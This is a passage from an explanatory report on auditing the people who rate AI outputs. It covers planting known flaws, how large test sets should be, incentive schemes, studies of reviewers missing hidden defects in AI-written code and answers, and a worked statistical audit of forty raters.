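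As the test gets longer, the strategic rater's chance of failing falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and so does the variance of the pass-or-fail result. A company therefore gains less certainty from a longer test than ordinary statistics would suggest. It should also set the pass mark close to the quality it wants, because raters have little reason to go far beyond it.

Paying raters in proportion to their average score would make pay more predictable, with variance falling as 1/n. But Liu, Cai and colleagues note that this gives the company less control over how carefully raters choose to work.

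They recommend a few tens of known-answer items, or up to a hundred, partly because raters can exploit a very small set. For a rater who handles 1,000 outputs, that is about 3% to 10% of the work, so the 32 items given by the square-root rule are near the bottom of the range.

### Realistic and obvious test items

Liu, Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot answers and chose the answer they thought was safer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were test items, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. The researchers told participants in the instructions that there would be a test and that it would look similar to the other questions.

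For 45 people, the test items were two ordinary pairs with a clear answer. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. Survey researchers often use instructions like this to check whether people are reading.

| Test items | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
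| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Obvious instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Realistic test items separated careful raters from careless ones better than obvious items did, as one would expect, since someone skimming for instructions can pass an obvious test without judging any of the answers. However, the gap between careful and careless raters was only four points larger on realistic items, and with so few people and questions, the standard error of that difference would be roughly five points. The experiment therefore offers only weak evidence for realistic items.

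It also doesn't show that realistic items made anyone more careful. Both groups had the same bonus, and no group worked without a test. Test items were also frequent, at two in nine, and nobody stayed long enough to learn what they looked like.

### Certain answers and easy flaws

People often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. If careful raters split evenly on a pair, a "wrong" choice isn't evidence of carelessness, and withholding a bonus for it would be unfair. Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore use a reward model to estimate the probability that people would prefer each answer, and choose the pairs for which the model is most confident as test items. On most of six data sets, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. For each of the two test items in the experiment, a reward model gave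 one answer a probability above 99.99% of being preferred.

A pair with such a certain answer is probably also an easy one. How much of a problem this is depends on the way in which raters are careless. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe two possibilities. In one, a rater sometimes picks at random without reading the answers. Easy items detect this well, because a random guess is wrong half the time even on the easiest pair.

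In the other, the rater reads everything but judges it less precisely. The probability of choosing the better answer is then

1 / ( 1 + exp(−θd) )

Here d is the difference in quality between the two answers, and θ is the rater's level of care, which is 1 for a fully careful rater. When θ is 0.5, the results depend strongly on the item.

| Fully careful rater chooses the better answer | Rater with half the care chooses it |
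|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 60% | 55% |

The less careful rater would make errors on 1% of pairs like those in the first row and 25% of pairs like those in the second. Test items with very certain answers can therefore catch raters who have stopped reading, but make superficial readers look reliable. Airports found the same ceiling effect with easy threat images.

A flaw can be certain but still hard to spot. For example, a rater may have to search for a cited reference to find out that it doesn't exist. Auditors could plant flaws like this, which an expert can confirm but a quick reading will not reveal, instead of relying on a reward model's confidence.

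Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, suggest also drawing test items from the AI system's past mistakes that people have since corrected. Because these mistakes occurred naturally, they avoid the problem of unrealistic planted images. But the collection will contain only mistakes that somebody caught, so it may still leave out the subtlest ones.

### How raters recognise test items

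Good test items are expensive to make, so companies reuse them, which helps raters recognise them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, built and tested a system in which workers pool information about the items they have seen. The system can spot test items drawn from a small set because they recur across the group more than ordinary items do. It still worked when the company randomised the test items or generated them automatically. Their later paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, traces the weakness to the limited size of the set.

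The size of the set therefore limits how often a company can plant flaws without giving them away. Suppose M raters each handle N outputs a month, and the company draws its planted flaws from a set of G items. At a planting rate of s, the raters see sMN planted flaws in all, so each item in the set appears sMN/G times. If r raters see each ordinary output, planted flaws will appear no more often than ordinary outputs only if

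s ≤ rG / (MN)

Suppose 50 raters each review 1,000 outputs a month, three raters see each ordinary output, and the test set has 100 planted flaws. Planted flaws can then make up at most 0.6% of the outputs each rater reviews without being shown to more raters than ordinary outputs are. At 3.2%, each planted flaw would be shown to 16 raters. To keep that number at three, the company would need about 530 planted flaws a month, and it would have to keep replacing them because an item that returns month after month also stands out.

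Even a rater who works alone can notice repeats. If nobody sees the same item twice, a set of 100 test questions lasts about three months at a planting rate of 3.2% but only one month at 10%. Raters who share information are a bigger problem than those who work alone, and many annotators talk to one another online.

### Telling raters which items are tests

People who recognise test items do not necessarily become careless on other items. When Checco and colleagues gave workers a tool that flagged likely test items, the workers spent more time on those items but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. This is still a problem for an audit, because if people take more care with the test items, their results on those items will overstate how well they do on the rest.

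A company that mainly wants better work may prefer to test people openly. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, studied test items that give workers feedback on their accuracy as they go. Workers drew a box around every face in an image, and some images had as many as 14 faces. They found a smaller share of the faces in images that had more. Checking a long chatbot answer is similar, because the rater does not know in advance how many flaws it contains.

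The researchers tried five common ways to improve the work:

- paying more for images with more faces
- paying bonuses afterwards
- splitting the task into smaller parts
- having workers improve on one another's answers
- adding test items with feedback

Only the test items with feedback helped. The best version tested people at the start and throughout the work, and added warnings and bonuses that depended on their results. It raised accuracy by 7.5% compared with no visible test items, and by 5.7% compared with a basic version. Most of the improvement therefore came from the schedule of the tests and the consequences attached to them.

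Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an earlier study by Le and others in which one question in four was a visible test. Workers in that study judged how relevant search results were, and they did best when the correct answers to the test questions were spread evenly over the possible categories. A company that applied this finding to flaw detection would make half its test items flawed. If 1% of ordinary items were flawed and a quarter of all items were tests, about 13% of the items raters saw would be flawed, and raters would get feedback on nearly all of those flaws. Such tests might make raters better at finding flaws, but they could also make them more likely to mark down sound answers.

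Epping and colleagues propose using separate items for feedback and measurement, which suits paid annotation. A company could teach annotators openly with the feedback items and still hide the ones it uses to estimate miss rates.

### Paying people to keep checking

A rater who could catch every flaw still has to decide whether careful checking is worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as AI systems improve, companies must pay much more to keep reviewers attentive, because when errors are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their effort on outputs that were already right. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, a company might rationally respond by limiting its use of AI, dropping the human check, or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

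Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond this way. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

The argument is easiest to see in an example that Yin and colleagues use. A rater chooses an effort, e, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of catching and correcting a flaw. The effort costs the rater e²/2. A share p of outputs are naturally flawed, and the company pays R for every output that is correct after the rater has dealt with it. The rater's expected pay for each output is

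R ( 1 − p(1 − e) )

Each extra unit of effort adds Rp to the rater's expected pay and costs the rater e, so the rater chooses e = Rp. To make the rater catch half of all flaws, the company must set R at 0.5/p. When p is 1%, the company pays 50 for each correct output, although the effort costs the rater only 0.125. Nearly all the money goes to outputs that would have been correct without the rater's effort.

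Planting flaws raises the return on effort because effort then makes a difference on more outputs. If the company pays for planted and ordinary outputs alike, the apparent prevalence, q, replaces the natural prevalence, p, and the rater chooses e = Rq. At a natural prevalence of 1%, planting flaws in 10% of outputs makes the return on effort 10.9 times as high.

| Natural prevalence | Payment needed without planting | With 5% planting | With 10% planting |
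|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 50 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 9.8 | 5.0 |

Without planting, the payment grows without limit as natural flaws become rarer. With planting, it levels off at 0.5/s.

Yin and colleagues propose a cheaper scheme, in which the company pays a bonus, b, only when a rater corrects a planted flaw. The rater then chooses e = sb, however common natural flaws are. The expected bonus is s × b × e = e², so catching half the flaws costs the company 0.25 per output on top of any base pay. This is far less than 50 because the company no longer pays extra for outputs that needed no correction.

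In this model, a higher bonus can make up for a lower planting rate, and vice versa. Planting at 1% with a bonus of 50 produces the same effort at the same cost as planting at 10% with a bonus of 5. A company worried about making flaws seem common could therefore plant fewer and pay more for each. Real raters may value a rare large bonus less than frequent small ones, so the two schemes would probably not be quite equivalent.

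Yin and colleagues also derive a best planting rate for a company that wants the most precise average from a fixed budget. If planted flaws cost nothing to make, and w is the base pay per output, it is

s = ( √( w(w + b²) ) − w ) / b²

With a base pay of 1, this gives 9% for a bonus of 10 and 2% for a bonus of 50. The formula balances the benefit of greater effort against the money spent on bonuses and the ordinary labels lost to planting. It leaves out any effect of planting on the criterion. In simulations using survey data, the full method matched the precision of standard methods for about 80% less money, but the simulation had workers behave according to the model.

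The claim that no payment based on accuracy alone can avoid the rising cost seems too strong. The proof requires one payment rule to work at every error rate, but a company that knows the error rate can adapt the rule to it. At a natural prevalence of 1%, paying 82 for each batch of 100 outputs with no errors left after the rater's review would also make the rater catch half the flaws, at an average cost of about 0.5 per output. However, the company would have to check every output in the batch itself, and would then hardly need the rater.

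None of these calculations include false alarms, because in the model, checking an output never turns a right answer into a wrong one. A company that paid raters for marking flaws would also have to penalise them for flagging known-answer items that have no flaws.

The incentive also depends on raters not recognising the planted flaws. Yin and colleagues show that effort on each output depends on how likely the rater thinks it is to be planted. Suppose a planting rate of 5% and a bonus of 10 lead the rater to catch half of all flaws. If the rater learns to recognise half the planted items at a glance, perhaps from a familiar prompt, they will check those thoroughly and catch every flaw in them. Any other output has only a 2.6% chance of being planted, so the rater catches just 26% of the flaws in the rest. The measured miss rate would fall from 50% to 37%, while the miss rate on natural flaws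 would rise from 50% to 74%.

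## Hidden defects in code and text that people review for AI systems

Paying raters to try harder helps only if they put the extra effort into checks that could reveal a flaw. In several recent experiments, people reviewed code or written answers from AI systems, a task much closer to a rater's job than searching bags or classifying cells. In most of these experiments, they missed more than half of the flaws, even though flaws were common.

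### Code that passed its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks and an AI coding agent to write the code. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had an obvious error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a hidden defect but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

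The hidden defects broke less obvious requirements. In one billing task, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results and left 43 (61%, with a Wilson interval of 49% to 71%). They recognised four of those 43 but failed to fix them, so a rater who only had to report defects would have done slightly better. Success varied greatly by task. Participants fixed 9 of 12 defects in the billing task but only 1 of 12 in a timetable task, where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes.

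In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed the defect, they made at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In 40 they checked something related to the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of those 35 cases, they had the evidence in front of them but did not recognize what it meant.

Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left in. Time was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they left in, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself.

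Two thirds of the tasks began with defective code, a far higher rate than any company would plant. Flaws can evidently go unnoticed even when they are very common. The paper does not report how often participants "corrected" code that was already right, so readers cannot tell whether those who fixed flaws were skilled or just cautious.

### After a visible failure

The order of the three task types varied between participants, so some encountered a hidden defect soon after a visible failure and others before it.

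| When the hidden defect came | Fixed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before that round's visible failure | 14 of 36 | 39% | 25% to 55% |
| Straight after the visible failure | 12 of 24 | 50% | 31% to 69% |
| After the visible failure and one correct task | 1 of 11 | 9% | 2% to 38% |

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people look harder, and that a single success is enough to relax them again. They call the evidence suggestive, which seems right. The last two intervals overlap, and they are too narrow anyway because they treat each task as independent, when only six people supplied all 11 cases in the bottom row. A test that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.046. (The counts are also one short. The paper elsewhere gives 40% for all 35 defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14 and not 13. Its other p-value, 0.023, fits 13 of 24 in the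 middle row.)

Also, if extra scrutiny had simply worn off, people should have returned to about 39%, but they dropped to 9%. The correct task may have made them complacent, or those six people may have been unlucky or less skilled. The groups also did partly different tasks, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The rise from 39% to 50% could easily be due to chance. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 320 hidden defects in each condition.

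### When to tell raters what they missed

A company that tells raters about each planted flaw as soon as they have judged it, as airports do, may produce the same kind of alertness. If so, denser planting leaves fewer items outside the alert periods. Suppose scrutiny rises for the L items after each disclosure, and the auditor plants flaws at random at a rate s. An item escapes the effect only if none of the L items before it carried a planted flaw, which has probability

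(1 − s)^L

| Planting rate | Unaffected items if alertness lasts 1 item | 10 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 3% | 97% | 74% | 22% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |

If a rater normally misses 30% of flaws but only 20% in the ten items after a disclosure, an audit that plants flaws in 1% of items would measure a miss rate of 29%, and one that plants them in 10% would measure 23.5%. These figures exclude any effect of prevalence itself.

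The auditor could count only the planted flaws that fall outside the alert periods. If flaws are planted at rate s in N items and alertness lasts L items, there would be about Ns(1 − s)^L usable flaws. This number is highest when s is 1/(L + 1), and planting more often than that yields fewer usable flaws. If alertness lasts ten items, the best rate is 9%, which gives 35 usable flaws per 1,000 items, compared with 21 at a rate of 20%. If it lasts 50 items, the best rate is 2%, which gives about seven.

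Nobody knows L for raters of AI outputs. *Looks Fine to Me* hints that it may be a single task, but its tasks each took several minutes. In Wolfe's skin lesion study, the effect of feedback lasted through the whole next block.

Delaying disclosure avoids the problem for everything the rater has already judged. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. The difference remained after adjusting for the task (p = 0.009), though practice could explain some of it. Participants did not check more often in the second round, but they recognised more defects through their checks. One participant said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap in the questions.

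Telling raters about planted flaws only after an audit protects that audit but may change how they work afterward. If a company reports results every month, its raters would be unaware of the practice only in the first month.

Never disclosing misses, as in the Boston study, changes the work least. But raters then can't learn from their misses, and they still see the flaws they catch, so heavy planting can still make flaws seem common. A company that wants to both measure and improve its raters would probably do best to withhold all results until it has planted enough flaws for its estimate, and then show each rater every planted flaw they missed.

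No study seems to have compared these options directly. A company could compare them by randomly assigning raters to immediate, delayed or no disclosure, planting the same flaws in every group's work, and having experts re-check a sample of each group's ordinary items.

### Answers that are usually right

Reviewers also start with a belief about how reliable the AI system is. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was correct most of the time, but not always. The model was wrong on 25% of the questions.

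In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, discussed each question with the model, then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting its first answer every time.

Each person had exactly one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got that question right, a miss rate of 62.5%. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that people also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the count slightly overstates how well people caught the errors themselves.

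Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers saw the model's written answer before they began, and half also got a model-generated list of points to check. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten others who researched the questions with no AI help averaged 73%.

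Looking things up made the freelancers more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of the freelancers who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people may have counted every true detail they confirmed as support for the conclusion. Raters can easily make the same mistake with a long answer that contains one invented reference, since most of what they look up will be accurate.

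As with the blood cells, overall accuracy hides this failure. A rater who accepted every answer in these experiments would miss every flaw but still score 75%, slightly more than the freelancers did.

Telling reviewers that a model performs badly may not help much either. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), clinicians assessed a model's answers to 319 medical exam questions, 80% of which it had got wrong. They learned of this error rate only before the last 170 questions. One clinician then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answer more often (58%, up from 46%). The nine others, who split the same questions between them, agreed with the model 54% of the time before and after. The comparison was not randomised, and the later questions may have been clearer. Still, a company that tells raters how many flaws to expect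 should not assume that they will all respond alike.

### Inserted and natural bugs

This matters for an audit only if planted flaws behave like natural ones. OpenAI had a chance to compare the two when it trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in review. They also ran an AI critic on the code and aimed for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

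For comparison, the researchers collected natural bugs from ChatGPT's output that a rater had already pointed out. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average. Airports have the opposite problem, since their planted threats tend to be too easy to spot.

The known natural bugs and the adversarially chosen bugs were selected in different ways. Suppose half of all natural bugs are easy, with a 10% chance that a reviewer misses them, and half are hard, with a 60% chance. The true average miss rate is 35%. Among bugs that one reviewer has already caught, only 31% are hard, so a second reviewer would miss about 25%. If contractors keep only the hard bugs, reviewers would miss 60%. Known natural bugs can therefore make reviewers look better than they are, and adversarially chosen bugs can make them look worse, even when both sets come from the same underlying mixture.

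The contractors who reviewed the code had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the text gives no percentage for the human catch rate. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to short reviews, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

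The researchers also looked for natural flaws that raters had missed. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% applies only to answers CriticGPT had flagged, but they suggest that a second rater without a critique can miss many of the same flaws as the first. An auditor who wants natural flaws for comparison should probably give the experts an AI critic and have them verify its claims, because AI critics also report problems that don't exist.

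CriticGPT, which was trained on planted bugs, learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. Becker's students had likewise improved mainly at finding the letter that the researchers planted most often.

OpenAI has since written on its alignment blog that CriticGPT shaped its later methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. OpenAI's newer code reviewer can look through a whole repository and run the code. If a reviewer like this screens outputs first, human raters will mostly see the flaws it missed. An auditor should then run planted flaws through the same reviewer and keep only those it misses.

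### Flaws made to order

Two collections of flawed items show how an auditor might produce many flaws to plant. Recchia and colleagues assembled FindTheFlaws from five sets of questions with correct and flawed solutions. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used AI models to insert errors into machine learning papers.

| Set | Where the flaws come from | Who or what checks them | Why they may be unrepresentative |
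|---|---|---|---|
| FindTheFlaws: TheoremQA | GPT-4 corrupts an expert's solution | The researchers review each one | The errors are deliberate |
| FindTheFlaws: MedQA | GPT-4's own mistakes on medical questions | Two clinicians and an answer key | The researchers chose mostly questions it got wrong |
| FindTheFlaws: GPQA | GPT-4 drafts a wrong solution and an expert usually revises it | Specialists, most with PhDs | The experts aimed to fool non-experts |
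| FindTheFlaws: Python650 | GPT-4 adds a bug to a person's program | Test cases and two programmers | GPT-4 had failed to spot every bug |
| FindTheFlaws: CELS | Models argue for both right and wrong answers | Two or three experts judge each sentence | Half the arguments defend a wrong answer on request |
| FLAWS | Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 undermines a claim in a paper | AI filters, with people checking a sample | The inserting model had failed to find each error |

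FLAWS is the most automated. A model lists a paper's main claims and alters the text to undermine each one. It then discards errors that are invalid or too easy, including any that a fresh copy of the same model can find. GPT 5 produced 9,154 errors, of which 468 (5%) passed the filters and left a paper that still compiled. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 4,025, of which 1,287 did. The final benchmark has 713 errors, one for each altered paper.

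Machine learning researchers checked 58 of these errors and judged 57 valid. With a sample that small, the true share of invalid errors could be anywhere from 0.3% to 9%. A rater who correctly passes an item with an invalid planted flaw is counted as missing it, so if 5% of the planted flaws were invalid, a perfect rater would appear to miss 5%.

The check established that the errors were real, but not that they resembled the mistakes researchers or AI systems make on their own. The filter also does not guarantee that people will find the errors hard to detect. The Python650 bugs had all escaped GPT-4, yet programmers in the human baseline for that set missed only about 2% of the flawed programs. They had to supply a failing input for each program they called wrong and four passing inputs for each one they called right, which may have made them do the kind of targeted check that participants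 in *Looks Fine to Me* often skipped. By contrast, a clinician who assessed the MedQA answers missed 56% of the flawed ones, although 72% of the answers in that comparison were flawed. An auditor therefore has to measure difficulty with people like the raters, doing the same task.

All these methods favour clear flaws, because an auditor needs to know the right answer. For 18% of the sentences in CELS, experts disagreed about whether the sentence was flawed, and Recchia and colleagues left those sentences out of their tests. Raters also have to judge such sentences in ordinary AI outputs, but planted flaws can't show how often raters misjudge them.

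## A worked audit of forty raters

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a company employs 40 people to rate a chatbot's answers. Each rates 1,000 answers over four weeks, and 1% of ordinary answers contain a flaw. In ordinary work the raters miss 30% of flawed answers, so in a month without planting they would see 400 flawed answers and approve 120 of them. The company does not know this miss rate, so it plants flaws for a month to measure it. It does not tell raters what they missed, and it will apply the result to later work without planting.

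### Chance alone

Assume first that every rater misses exactly 30% of flaws and that planting flaws doesn't change how anyone rates. Any difference between the audit's result and the true miss rate is then due to chance.

| Planting rate | Planted flaws per rater | Apparent prevalence | 95% margin, one rater | Wilson interval, one rater | 95% margin, pool of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 1.5% | ±40 points | 4% to 62% | ±6.4 points |
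| 2% | 20 | 3.0% | ±20 points | 15% to 52% | ±3.2 points |
| 10% | 100 | 10.9% | ±9.0 points | 22% to 40% | ±1.4 points |
| 30% | 300 | 30.7% | ±5.2 points | 25% to 35% | ±0.8 points |

The margins are 1.96 standard errors. With only five planted flaws, the Wilson interval is the one to use. The Wilson intervals assume that the rater missed 30% of the planted flaws, except in the first row. There, 30% of five flaws is not a whole number, so the interval is for one miss in five. Two misses would give 12% to 77%.

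An auditor can learn almost nothing about one rater from five planted flaws. A rater who misses 30% of flaws in the long run will catch all five about one time in six, so if all 40 raters missed flaws at that rate, about seven would finish the month with a perfect record. Across the pool, five flaws per rater add up to 200, which is enough to distinguish a workforce that misses 30% from one that misses 15%.

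### Why differences between raters widen the pool's interval

Suppose the raters' true miss rates differ, averaging 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the company only wants to know how these 40 people did, and each sees the same number of planted flaws, the differences don't make the result less accurate, because the audit has measured everyone.

Usually, though, the company wants to know about next quarter's workforce, or about a much larger pool from which it picked these 40. It may then have picked unusually careful people. The variance of the pool's average is

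τ²/R + ( m(1 − m) − τ² ) / (Rn)

Here R is the number of raters, n is the number of planted flaws each rater sees, m is the average miss rate and τ is the standard deviation of the raters' true miss rates. A single hit or miss has variance m(1 − m), of which τ² comes from differences between raters and the rest from chance within each rater's work. Planting more flaws per rater averages out the chance variation, but averaging out the differences between raters requires more raters.

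With τ at ten points, the pool's margins grow to 6.9, 4.4, 3.4 and 3.2 points for the four planting rates. Raising the rate from 2% to 30% takes fifteen times as many planted flaws but narrows the margin by about a quarter. Even unlimited planting would leave a margin of 3.1 points. An auditor can allow for this without knowing τ by dividing the standard deviation of the 40 measured miss rates by √40, which gives a standard error that includes both sources of variation.

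The choice of flaws matters in the same way. Suppose the company shows each answer, planted or not, to four raters, so that planting at 0.5% uses 50 different flaws. If the flaws' miss rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the chance selection of those 50 adds a standard error of 2.8 points. Showing the same 50 flaws to more raters would not reduce this error.

### Adding the distortion

Now let the miss rate respond to planting. For illustration only, assume that it falls in a straight line against the log-odds of apparent prevalence, from 30% at 1% to 12% at 50%, which are the miss rates of the Boston radiologists in the clinic and in the later session:

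m(q) = 0.12 − 0.0392 ln( q / (1 − q) )

At an apparent prevalence of 50%, the logarithm of the odds is zero and the miss rate is 12%. Each doubling of the odds lowers the miss rate by 2.7 points. Two data points cannot show that the line is straight, though the logarithmic pattern in the phone-game data makes that plausible. Rarity may also explain only part of the Boston gap.

The bias is the difference between 30% and the miss rate in the planted stream. To put bias and chance on one scale, the auditor can use the root mean squared error, which is the typical distance between the audit's result and the truth:

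√( bias² + m(1 − m)/n )

For the pool, n is the total number of planted flaws that all the raters met.

| Planting rate | Miss rate while planting | Bias | Chance error, one rater | Combined error, one rater | Chance error, pool | Combined error, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 28.4% | 1.6 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 27.3% | 2.7 | 14.1 | 14.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 2% | 25.6% | 4.4 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
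| 5% | 22.8% | 7.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 20.2% | 9.8 | 4.0 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 15.2% | 14.8 | 2.1 | 15.0 | 0.3 | 14.8 |

(Errors and bias are in percentage points.)

For the pool, the combined error is smallest, at 3.4 points, when the planting rate is about 0.7%, and rates from 0.5% to 1% are nearly as good. For a single rater, the best rate is about 4.5%, with an error of 9.3 points, and rates from 3% to 7% come within half a point of that. The square-root rule, which is designed to produce accurate answers rather than to measure raters, would give each rater 32 test items, a rate of 3.2%.

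Denser planting makes the pool's result look better but less accurate. With 10% planting, the audit would give a miss rate of about 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 21.5%. The company would then expect its raters to pass 81 flaws in a month without planting, when they would actually pass 120.

If the raters differ by ten points, the pool's smallest error rises to about 3.7 points. The best planting rate hardly changes, because the differences add the same amount in every row.

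Permanent planting, as at airports, would remove most of the bias. A company that only wants to rank its raters can also ignore a shift that affects everyone equally. With a spread of ten points, about 80 planted flaws per rater would give a reliability of 0.8. The company could reach that number by planting at 8% for one month or 2% for four months.

### How the best rate moves

The best rate depends on how strong the distortion is, which the company does not know when it starts.

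| Assumption | Best rate, pool | Error, pool | Best rate, one rater | Error, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.7% | 3.4 points | 4.5% | 9.3 points |
| Half the effect (30% falling to 21%) | 1.3% | 2.6 points | 9% to 10% | 6.5 points |
| Full effect, twelve weeks instead of four | 0.5% | 2.4 points | 2.5% | 7.1 points |
| No effect | as high as the company can afford | 0.4 points at 30% | as high as the company can afford | 2.6 points at 30% |

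The best planting rate is lower for a longer audit. At any given rate, tripling the amount of work triples the number of planted flaws, which reduces the chance error but not the bias. Lowering the rate gives up some of that reduction in chance error in order to reduce the bias.

The weaker effect may be more realistic for this company, because it gives raters no feedback, and prevalence made little difference without feedback in Wolfe's skin lesion study. A company that announced each planted flaw would have more reason to plan for the full effect. If the flaws are borderline, the shift could go the other way and make raters miss more during planting. The combined error would still be about the same size, because it depends on the square of the bias.

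### The same twenty flaws in a burst

So far the auditor has planted flaws at random and at a constant rate throughout the month. Raters therefore have no pattern to learn, and the audit samples both their good days and their bad days.

The auditor could instead put all 20 of a rater's planted flaws into 100 answers, about two days' work. For those answers, the planting rate would be 20% and the apparent prevalence 20.8%. If raters adjusted immediately, the bias would be 12.8 points instead of 4.4. The other 900 answers would be free of planted flaws, though raters might keep their changed habits when rating them.

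A burst could still measure raters well if they adjusted slowly, since they would see most of the planted flaws before their habits changed. But nobody knows how quickly raters of AI outputs adjust, so bursts are better suited to improving raters than to measuring them.

### A falling rate in the search for gravitational lenses

Another option is to start with a high planting rate and lower it over time. Space Warps, an online project in which volunteers search telescope images for gravitational lenses, has done this on a very large scale. A gravitational lens is a galaxy, or a group of galaxies, whose gravity bends the light of a more distant object into arcs or several images. In the first search, the organisers expected only one lens in about 5,000 images.

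*Crowd-sourcing the Discovery of Gravitational Lenses* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes how about 37,000 volunteers went through 430,000 images in eight months. The organisers mixed in known-answer images, which were either real images with a simulated lens added or real images that experts had found to be empty. Known-answer images made up 40% of a volunteer's first 20 images, about 30% of the next 20, 20% of the 20 after that, and 10% from then on. After each one, a message told the volunteer whether they had been right.

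At first, half of the known-answer images contained a lens. A volunteer saw about nine simulated lenses in the first 60 images, while the chance of a real one among 60 ordinary images was about 1 in 80. The organisers worried that this would make people see lenses where there were none, so they showed the current frequency of simulated lenses on screen and kept reminding volunteers that real ones are rare.

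*Crowdsourced lens finding with Space Warps* (Sonnenfeld, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 search in which volunteers saw one known-answer image in three for the first 15 images, one in five for the next 25, and one in ten after that. The team did not let the rate fall to zero because they wanted volunteers to stay alert, and a long run of empty images might lead people to answer "no" by default.

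Even the lowest rate of known-answer images was high for an audit. If half of those images still contained a lens, simulated lenses made up 5% of the images an experienced volunteer saw, about 250 times the natural rate of lenses.

A falling rate suits newcomers, who have to learn what a lens looks like, and it quickly shows the organisers who is good at finding them. It is a poor way to measure the effect of planting, because volunteers gain practice as the rate falls and either change could affect how often they miss lenses. A company could treat the early period, when planted items are most frequent, as training and count only later answers. On the first Space Warps schedule, a rater who gave 1,000 answers would see 112 known-answer items, 94 of them after the rate reached its 10% minimum, so the company would exclude only 18.

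The most recent complete change of schedule was to drop the fall altogether. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A* (2025), which reports a search of early images from the Euclid space telescope, describes a steady rate of about one in ten. The known-answer images came from a stock of 7,320 without a lens and 4,386 with a simulated one. The project estimated how often a volunteer recognised each kind as

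(1 + number right) / (2 + number seen)

A newcomer's estimated miss rate starts at 50% and changes as evidence comes in. Using the same formula for the forty raters would avoid overrating some of them. A rater who had caught all five planted flaws would get an estimated miss rate of 14% rather than zero.

### Rough measurements of many people

Space Warps uses these estimates to weight each volunteer's answers, which doesn't require them to be precise. In the first search, the weighted answers identified 94% of the simulated lenses. When Marshall and colleagues reran the analysis with every volunteer counted equally, the figure never reached 80%.

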